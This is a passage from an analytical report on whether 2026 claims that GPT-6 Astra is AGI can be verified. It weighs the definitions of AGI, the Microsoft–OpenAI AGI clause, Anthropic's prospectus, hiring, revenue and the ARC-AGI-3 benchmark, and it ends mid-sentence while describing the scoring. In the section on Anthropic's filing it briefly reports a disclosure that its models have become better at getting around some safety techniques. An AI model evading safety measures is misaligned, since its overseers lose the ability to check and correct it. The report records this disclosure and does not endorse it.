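# Can Company Claims of Artificial General Intelligence Be Verified? Benchmarks, Independent Tests and Layoffs as Evidence

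## What companies claim and why it is hard to check

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI with roughly human breadth and level of ability. The researcher Melanie Mitchell recounts in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (Scientific American, 2024) that computer scientists took up the term around 2000, when some of them felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Several of the largest AI companies now say they are pursuing AGI, but they have not agreed on a definition, so there is no agreed test for it.

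In September 2026, two executives said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived or virtually arrived. One was Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, who was talking about GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released on September 3. The other was Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. Neither named a test that would support the claim. Whether outsiders can check such a claim depends on what the two men said and what AGI means.

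### The statements of September 2026

At a briefing before the launch, Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to the Australian magazine Information Age. He guessed that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time, and I think it might be about this model". He ended the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

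He had said much the same, with more hedging, shortly before the announcement in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Asked whether ever more capable AIs must end up uncontrollable, he answered that this was the core of a new phase and that "in some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now". He said the model that crosses "most people's AGI threshold" might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the one after, so his prediction is as much about people's opinions as about the models. Earlier in the interview he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment on which everyone would agree.

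Huang was blunter. He wrote "AGI has arrived" on X over the weekend after the launch, in a post that also advertised Nvidia's products. Duprey (2026), in *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*, notes that he was responding to the news that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's flagship hardware. The training used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more to come, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

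Some coverage went further than Brockman did. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing the Washington Post, that he told reporters Astra qualifies as AGI. The article quotes him less definitely, leaving it to readers to decide and adding, "I think we're there." *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) attributes the claim to OpenAI as a company and says it sees Astra as the likely onset of AGI. But *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) notes that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. When a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (it once did, in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft) and that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quoting the news site The New Stack).

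The record therefore contains one executive's personal belief and a name for a period, but no finding by the company. That makes the claim harder to check, because nobody can specify a result that would show an "era" had failed to begin, whereas a company that formally declared AGI could fairly be expected to say what it had measured. Shortly before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast quoted by Information Age, though he also thought it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

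Not all of OpenAI's main rivals followed. Two weeks after the launch, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, opened an institute to study what comes after AGI and described AGI as close, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. In October, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis predicted that AGI would arrive in 2028, or perhaps 2029, with several technical problems still to solve, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). Hassabis sets a higher bar for AGI than Brockman does. According to Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, he wants the full range of human cognitive abilities at a reasonably even level, and has proposed a thought experiment in which a system is trained only on what people knew in 1910 to see whether it arrives at general relativity. That would be a real test, but only someone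 able to train a frontier model from scratch could run it.

"Proto-AGI", a looser label for an early or incomplete form of AGI, falls between saying that AGI is close and saying that it has arrived. Bauschard, who writes about AI in education, applied it to Astra the day after the launch. He thought the evidence showed a major advance in learning and computer use, but not human-level ability across ordinary life or superiority at most paid work. The label is a reasonable summary of mixed evidence, but it is even harder to check than a claim of AGI because nobody has said how much of AGI a system must have to qualify.

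### Earlier claims

Such claims, and disputes over them, predate 2026. In 2023 Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) observes that people largely agreed about what GPT-4 had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. According to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), Elon Musk argued in court filings against OpenAI that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI. The same paper cites Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who speculated that some commercial models had reached a kind of AGI and pointed to the coding ability of Claude, her company's model.

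Huang had already declared in March 2026 that AGI had arrived, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. If he was right then, AGI did not arrive with Astra.

### Five families of definition

Most of the definitions in use fall into five groups, which differ in what they count as the achievement.

Economic definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Applying this definition would require a list of the work, a standard of quality, and rules on cost and human supervision, none of which the Charter provides. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the phrase also hides a value judgement, because what counts as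 economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Fletcher and Khan describe a more concrete proposal from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the job and the employer then hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, had arrived once agents could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

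Small changes in wording can shift expert forecasts by decades. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Performance definitions are based on whether a system matches people at cognitive tasks, rather than on the labour market. Google uses one, defining AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". OpenAI's second definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", is also of this kind, so the company can apply two different standards to the same model. The problem with such definitions is that someone has to choose the tasks, and it is often the party making the claim.

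A third approach uses several levels instead of a single threshold. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal by Google DeepMind researchers, graded systems separately on performance and breadth, which everyday talk about AGI conflates. The levels run from "Emerging" through "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". "Emerging AGI" equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and the researchers put the ChatGPT and Gemini models of the time at that level. "Competent AGI" is closest to what most people had meant by AGI. Scientific American noted that the proposal did not settle which tasks to use or how many make a system general.

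Psychometric definitions of AGI draw on tests of human mental ability. Thirty-three authors proposed that AGI should match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten domains of ability, which they took from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model in intelligence research. Excelling in seven of the ten is not enough. When the group applied adapted human tests to AI models, they found a "jagged" profile, strong on knowledge but very weak on some basic abilities, above all storing long-term memories. Decades of research have shown what these tests measure in people, but it is an open question whether they measure the same thing in a machine.

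The researcher François Chollet rejects performance as a measure of intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills it was not prepared for, and he designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory. He argues that a developer can raise a system's score on any known task with enough training data, so a high score on familiar material is weak evidence of how the system would handle something new. Critics answer that the puzzles may mostly measure skill at that kind of puzzle.

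Some people decline to define AGI at all. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that no general intelligence exists, "artificial or natural", and that AGI is "a very good marketing slogan".

### One claim, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones introduces a procedure called DAF-AGI to show how much the choice of definition matters. It rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether it yields a usable test, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies whom or what the system must match, and keeps the same threshold over time. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a positive verdict and who certifies that verdict. No family of definitions scored high on all five criteria, and the economic family, with the OpenAI Charter as its example, scored partial on every one.

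The paper then tests a typical claim against each family. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Family | Verdict on the claim | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Can pass | The claimant's tasks must count as broad enough |
| Economic | Undecided | Needs evidence that AI substitutes for labour across much of the economy |
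| Breadth and level | Does not pass | DeepMind's researchers rated the systems "Emerging" |
| Psychometric | Does not pass | Severe gaps, notably in long-term memory storage |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Does not pass | The best entry in a 2025 contest solved 24% of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles |

On this analysis, much of the claim's appeal comes from combining a standard that sounds demanding, the "well-educated adult", with a requirement to beat that adult only on selected tasks. The psychometric definition uses the same adult but requires parity in every area. A defender of the claim can reply that the strict definitions set the bar absurdly high, and that a system which does most of what an educated adult is paid to do should not fail because it cannot form memories as a person does. Aguilera Briones grants the reply some force but treats it as an argument about which definition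 should apply. That seems right, and further test scores cannot settle that argument.

The verdicts deserve less weight. One author devised the criteria, selected the definitions, reconstructed the claim and gave all the scores, and the paper acknowledges that no second rater has repeated the exercise. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025. On launch day Brockman announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a newer version of Chollet's benchmark, so the last row of the table describes an older generation of systems, though the foundation behind the benchmark still declined to call Astra AGI. The economic row is less dated. If the Charter's definition applies, someone has to show that AI can replace people across much of the economy, and a demonstration on chosen tasks is not enough. Low adoption would not refute the claim either, since a system may be able to do a job long before employers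 let it.

### The case for and the case against

Not everyone who thinks AGI is already here is selling it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that it had arrived with large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, from September 2026, Agüera y Arcas says that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were barely articulate but general, because predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of nearly everything people write about. Once a model has language, there is no fixed list of things people can ask it to do. On this view, the people making the recent fuss about AGI are confusing *general* with *superhuman*.

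This position is coherent, and it fits the original meaning of the term better than most company definitions do. It also makes reaching AGI less significant. If the models of 2023 qualify, we learn almost nothing about what Astra can do from knowing that it qualifies too.

Two pioneers of AGI research whom Musser interviewed disagree with it. Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first, which is close to Chollet's point. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and says it speeds up his work but does nothing he could not do himself, and he finds that it lacks a creative spark.

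Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He is confident that people will find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Unlike most statements in this debate, that prediction can be tested, but it relies on a strict definition of AGI. A model might fail at a child's task and still outperform people at most paid work, which is all the Charter's definition requires. Walsh also doubts that there will ever be a single test, because of the word "general". Johnson does not believe, on the public evidence, that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her argument is a reason to call Brockman's claim unsupported, but not to call it false.

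### Obstacles to checking

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI, outsiders would still face several difficulties in checking a company's claim, the most obvious being the company's financial interest. Investors value OpenAI at more than $852 billion, and the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. Walsh attributes the talk of AGI to OpenAI's need to "achieve" it so that it can keep raising funds. But Aguilera Briones notes that a company may gain from appearing close to AGI when dealing with investors and far from it when dealing with regulators. Fletcher and Khan argue that the company that writes the definition also influences what everyone else measures. A company with these incentives may be telling the truth, but it would have reason to make the same claim if it were false.

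A second difficulty is that developers have models nobody else can examine. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 had finished training by about August 2022, yet OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November on an older model and released GPT-4 only in March 2023. For about half a year, the company knew things about the state of AI that the public could not check. With Astra, the gap is partly due to restrictions on the released versions. A limited group of organisations got the model first, and both their version and the one for ordinary subscribers block its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI then dropped the planned rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Live Science's October 2026 article *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. An executive can therefore speak from experience with models that others have not used, and a critic who finds a mistake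 in the public version has not shown that the internal one would make it.

Secrecy about methods also makes AGI claims hard to check. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI was not discussing Astra's architecture or other internal details, apart from the number of chips. Several definitions of AGI depend on how a system handles problems it has not seen before, and outsiders cannot tell which problems are new to a system without knowing what it was trained on. Independent researchers and benchmark makers also warned in Live Science that Astra's record scores owed much to heavy tuning of the prompts, the instructions a model receives during a test.

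Finally, the threshold for AGI keeps changing. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots continued to struggle with handling objects, and AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, as Mitchell told Scientific American. Dropping physical tasks made the target easier. For decades, researchers had tended to redraw the boundary of real intelligence whenever a program crossed it, first at chess and later at Go. Musser suggests that companies are now doing the reverse, trying to erase the distinction between real intelligence and what their programs do. Moving the threshold in either direction makes a test unreliable, and testers can prevent this by setting the tasks and the pass mark before they see the results.

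### How to weigh a piece of evidence

No single observation is going to prove that a system is AGI, or that it is not. One can still ask how far an observation should move an open-minded person, and the likelihood ratio gives the answer a number. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the claim is true) ÷ P(observation, if the claim is false)

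A ratio above 1 favours the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. If the ratio is 1, the observation is not evidence either way, however impressive it looks. The new odds that the claim is true are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio.

Suppose a man says he speaks fluent Portuguese, and you think there is a 20% chance that he does (odds of 1 to 4). He then orders a coffee in flawless Portuguese. Perhaps 99 in 100 fluent speakers could do that, but so could 60 in 100 people who falsely claim to be fluent, since it is one of the first things people learn. Fluent speakers are therefore 1.65 times as likely to succeed (99 ÷ 60), which raises the chance that he is fluent to about 29%. Suppose you had instead asked him to interpret a phone call between two strangers from Recife, and he had managed it. If 90 in 100 fluent speakers could do that but only 3 in 100 of the others, the ratio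 would be 30, and the chance would rise from 20% to about 88%. Interpreting the call is much better evidence because someone who was not fluent would probably have failed, and because he did not choose the test.

The numbers are guesses, as they usually will be for AGI, but it is still useful to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. The comparison also requires a definition of AGI, since nobody can estimate how likely an observation is "if the claim is true" without knowing what the claim is. By this test, the statements of September 2026 are weak evidence. If Astra were AGI by some reasonable standard, OpenAI's president would very probably say something like "Welcome to the AGI era". He might well say the same if Astra were only a strong new model from a company about to sell shares, so the ratio is not far above 1. The ratio for Huang's statement is even lower,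 because he had said the same thing in March, before Astra was on the market.

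## Contracts, filings and hiring at the AI companies

Brockman risked very little when he welcomed reporters to the AGI era. A company risks more when it signs a contract whose payments depend on AGI, files a document that investors can sue over, or hires people its software might soon replace. Economists call such conduct a costly signal. It is informative to the extent that a company that did not believe its own claim would lose too much by imitating it. Until April 2026, OpenAI had a contract with Microsoft under which declaring AGI would have financial consequences.

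### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft became partners in July 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing power and planned to raise it by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the deal through OpenAI's announcements. The contract's definition of AGI stayed private until the contract became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman (The Verge, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026). The companies had taken the definition almost word for word from OpenAI's Charter.

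Billions of dollars depended on the wording of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, so the Charter's vagueness, which may be tolerable in a mission statement, mattered more there. OpenAI also had the first say on whether it had reached AGI. Under the old deal, Microsoft could have lost access the moment OpenAI declared AGI, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

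In 2023 the companies apparently agreed on a more concrete definition, under which AGI would exist only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison quotes this from a December 2024 report by the news site The Information, which was based on documents OpenAI had given to investors.

That profit threshold has little to do with intelligence. Its main purpose seems to have been to let Microsoft earn its return before it could lose its rights. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion on an investment of about $13 billion. Profit has an advantage over the Charter's wording because accountants can measure it. But the reported test was whether the systems *could* generate the profit,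 so someone would still have had to forecast it.

### The expert panel

In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, published on October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still declare AGI, but that an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Several commercial terms depended on the panel's decision. The last column of the table gives the terms that replaced them six months later.

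| Term | If the panel verified AGI | If it did not | Since April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Ends | Continues | Continues through 2030, up to a cap |
| Exclusive access to OpenAI's models for outside developers through Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Ends | Continues | Ended |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, no longer exclusive | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
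| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | End at once | End after 2030 | Not mentioned in the announcement |

A positive verdict would mostly have benefited OpenAI. It could have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft, which received 20% according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and sold its models through other clouds. A negative verdict would have left Microsoft's privileges in place, so Microsoft had a financial reason to contest a weak claim. It was also much better informed than most critics, because its research rights covered models that OpenAI had built only for internal use. But Microsoft also had some reason to want a positive verdict, because it owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion that a verified AGI would probably have made more valuable.

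The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* also pointed out that the companies had not disclosed who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. Around the same time, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" when they got there, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. If the panel had applied a private definition, the public might have learned only its verdict.

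On February 27, 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later, the companies removed AGI from the payment terms. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) said that OpenAI would now pay Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and did not mention AGI or the panel. Willison took the phrase to mean that the clause was no longer in effect, as did Foley (2026), who covers Microsoft for an advisory firm, in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*.

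Both companies had ordinary commercial reasons for the change. OpenAI could now sell all its products on any cloud, while Microsoft would be paid whatever OpenAI declared and no longer had to share its own revenue with OpenAI. Still, the trade is a small piece of evidence about what OpenAI's leaders expected. From October to April, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, but OpenAI never announced one. It then gave up that option in exchange for capped payments until 2030.

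Leaders who expected a panel to certify AGI within months would have wanted a lot in return for that concession. The size of the cap is secret, so they may have got it. They may also have preferred certainty to a long fight with Microsoft. The episode is weak evidence that they did not think AGI, as the contract defined it, was close. It is not direct evidence about Astra, which came out in September.

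Outsiders lost a poor check on AGI claims when the clause was removed. If Brockman had announced the AGI era while the panel was still in the contract, Microsoft could have asked whether he was making a formal declaration. If he had said yes, the claim would have gone to the panel, which could have rejected it. By September, he could correctly tell a reporter that the term no longer triggered anything.

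### Prospectuses and slogans

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement includes the prospectus that investors read. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, or was misleading because it left out a material fact. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks underwriting the sale are also liable unless they can show that they took reasonable care to check the statement.

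Courts dismiss statements as "puffery" when they are too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, and the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era" is a good candidate. Fraud law also covers remarks made outside a prospectus, including remarks by private companies selling shares. But an investor suing under the main federal rule has to show that the speaker misstated a material fact knowingly or recklessly.

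A company gets some legal protection, but not complete protection, by wording a claim in its prospectus as an opinion ("we believe"). In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue even over a sincere opinion if the company left out facts about its basis and the omission made the opinion misleading.

Legal liability does not verify a company's claims. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and the SEC's staff do not run the models. The threat of a lawsuit encourages a company to be careful about what it signs, but any test of the claims comes later, after somebody has lost money.

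### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and went public in November. The filing's most striking statements about what its models can do appear among the risk factors, where a company lists what might go wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research.

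A week later, in an amendment filed on November 2, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The definition comes from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safety measures to the abilities of its models. Meeting the definition would trigger extra safety rules.

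This statement is more useful than "AGI has arrived" because it refers to a written threshold with consequences for the company. But Anthropic wrote the threshold and based the warning on its internal estimates and expectations for future models. The phrase "may imminently" is also quite vague.

Companies have a legal incentive to issue warnings of this kind, which makes the warnings weaker evidence of what their models can do. Shareholders can sue over a danger the company failed to mention, but they have little to complain about if it mentions one that never materialises. We should therefore expect a company with careful lawyers to warn about powerful AI whether or not its own models are very powerful.

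Nolan called the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company trying to go public. They fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", models that have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and harm that might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought by contrast that Anthropic played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound as much as possible like a normal company.

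Both reactions are reasonable. The warnings are extraordinary compared with those in other prospectuses but mild compared with the public statements of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mowshowitz's reading of the core business plan is more useful for the question of AGI. He says the plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Since Anthropic describes this as something it must still achieve, it is not presenting its current models as the finished product.

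Anthropic also writes in the filing that it believes knowledge workers' output represented "more than $40 trillion in economic value globally in 2025" (quoted in Scherer, 2026, *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*). In August, when the reported figure was $30 trillion, Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth 30 trillion* (2026) reported that Anthropic was counting all the work that AI models could complete, instead of starting from what companies spend on software.

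Scherer takes this as a claim that Anthropic's technology could perform virtually all knowledge work. The quoted passage is more modest, since Anthropic describes its near-term opportunity as making knowledge workers more productive. He also thinks that the number is more than twice what it should be:

- Americans earn about $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries, and he assumes that knowledge workers receive two-thirds of it, or $8 trillion.
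- The United States accounts for about 43% of the world's knowledge- and technology-intensive work, so the global total would be $8 trillion ÷ 0.43, or $18.6 trillion.

He admits the calculation is rough. It also measures pay, whereas Anthropic refers to economic value, which should be higher because employers generally hire people who produce more than they cost. The gap between the two estimates shows how uncertain the size of the market is, and neither measures how much of the work a model can do.

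OpenAI, whose president made the September claim, has provided less to examine. In June 2026 the company announced that it had submitted a confidential S-1 and that going public "may be a while", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that Altman repeated in September that the company would not rush to go public.

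AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its IPO filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. By December 1, OpenAI had moved its IPO to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). For now, the public cannot check whether OpenAI mentions AGI, or what it means by the term, in a filing it can be sued over.

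OpenAI is also raising money privately. In September, the month of Brockman's announcement, it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had expected, EconoTimes reported. The investors may have doubted OpenAI's profits rather than its technology, so the cut is weak evidence about AGI.

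### Enforcement against exaggerated AI claims

US regulators have acted against exaggerated AI claims mainly where there was a plain fact to check. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had misrepresented their use of AI. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with misleading investors who had put in more than $42 million. He had told them that AI completed the purchases, but prosecutors said workers in the Philippines made them by hand.

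The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, brought a case closer to the AGI question against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer. In an order finalised in February 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. Advertisers need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. In August 2025 the FTC finalised another order, against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC put the detector's accuracy on general text at 53%.

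These cases all concerned smaller companies' specific statements about their products, and none tested a claim of AGI. The FTC could ask to see the tests behind an advertisement that a model could replace a lawyer, but if a company said only that we live in the AGI era, the FTC would first have to show that the company had claimed something specific. Companies therefore have a legal reason to be vague, which makes their claims harder to check.

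### Would a company with AGI stop hiring?

A company that owned software able to do most economically valuable work would probably be the first to use it. The argument goes that it would then have little reason to keep recruiting expensive people.

Anthropic is hiring quickly. It had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Hale (2026) reported in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that staff cost the company more than $100,000 per person per month. That figure includes pay in shares, which accounted for $1.9 billion of the rise in personnel costs in the first half of 2026, compared with only $510 million in cash. Even so, a company does not pay this much for people it considers redundant. No equivalent headcount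 is available for OpenAI, the company that made the claim, because its filing is still confidential.

High revenue per employee does not necessarily show that AI is doing the work of missing staff. Anthropic's rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) compares this with $7.2 million at Nvidia and $5.6 million at Supermicro, which builds servers. Companies that sell or rent out expensive equipment tend to have high revenue per employee whether or not AI does their work, and Anthropic spent almost three times as much on computing as on staff in the first half of 2026.

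Another good reply to the hiring argument is that capable AI can make additional employees more valuable. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks of staff time, and AI takes over all but one of them. If lower costs lead the company to run twenty times as many projects, it needs twice as many staff as before. The remaining week of human work now limits how many projects the company can run, so people who can do that work are worth more.

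This reply fails if AI can also do the last week better and more cheaply. So the weight hiring deserves depends on the definition of AGI. Suppose 95 in 100 fast-growing AI companies without AGI would be adding staff. Suppose 60 in 100 companies with AGI as the Charter defines it would be too, because "most" work leaves some for people. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.63 (60 ÷ 95), lowering a 20% chance of AGI to about 14%. If AGI means AI that does *every* task better and more cheaply, perhaps only 10 in 100 would still be adding staff, and the 20% chance would fall below 3%.

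Those figures are guesses, and the September headcount mostly reflects decisions made before Astra's release. A hiring freeze would not settle the matter either, because a company might stop hiring if it had run short of money. Employers elsewhere may likewise have several reasons for layoffs they attribute to AI.

### Revenue and the value of work

If AI were already doing a large share of the world's knowledge work, that might show in the revenue of the companies that sell it. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier. Four such quarters would bring in about $68 billion, which is about 0.17% of the $40 trillion that Anthropic assigns to knowledge work and 0.37% of Scherer's estimate of $18.6 trillion.

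Anthropic's large customers also spend little on it relative to their size. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but in the third quarter those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it, according to Fried. The technology analyst Ben Bajarin took the customer figures as a sign that "we are so early". We would also see such figures if the models could not do much of these companies' work, and we cannot tell from spending alone which explanation is right.

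The 0.17% figure divides Anthropic's revenue by the total value of knowledge work, so it doesn't measure the share of that work Anthropic's models do. A customer who expects a model to save $2,000 of an employee's time may pay only $100 for it, and Anthropic's revenue includes only the $100. If every purchase were like that, $68 billion of revenue would correspond to $1.36 trillion of work, or 3.4% of the total.

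Competition can widen the gap by forcing prices down without reducing the work the model does. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

Revenue can also exaggerate the value produced. Companies pay for pilot projects that produce nothing useful, and 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. Fried reported that some outside experts suspect many of these customers were using Claude's answers to train other models, work that the $40 trillion figure is not meant to measure.

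Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure, with payments extending to 2045. Its customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future revenue by the end of September, according to Sacra. Commitments this large would be very expensive if demand fell short, so they are good evidence that Anthropic expects demand to grow enormously. They are weaker evidence about its present models, since a company could make the same commitments based on models it has yet to build.

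Even a perfect forecast of Anthropic's revenue would not show how capable its models were. If several companies had AGI and competed on price, each might earn less from it than a monopolist would earn from a much weaker system.

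## Benchmarks and test batteries

Testing a model on tasks gives more direct evidence of what it can do than revenue or hiring does. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. OpenAI published dozens of benchmark scores when it launched GPT-6 Astra. The one that mattered most in the argument about AGI was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest of François Chollet's puzzle benchmarks. On the same day, the benchmark's makers published a score of 62.7% for Astra on the same puzzles, and both figures are correct.

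### The games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 short video games built by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and, in some games, the option of clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go", and they wait for the player to move, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the games as testing four abilities: exploring, working out how an unfamiliar world behaves, working out what the goal is, and planning how to reach it.

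The foundation has published 25 of the games as a demonstration and keeps the other 110 hidden. It uses 55 of those to test commercial models and reserves the rest for a competition.

To set a human standard, the foundation paid nearly 500 members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and it could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. Across the 25 games, players finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

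The score depends on how many actions a model needs. For each level, the foundation takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it and compares the model with that:

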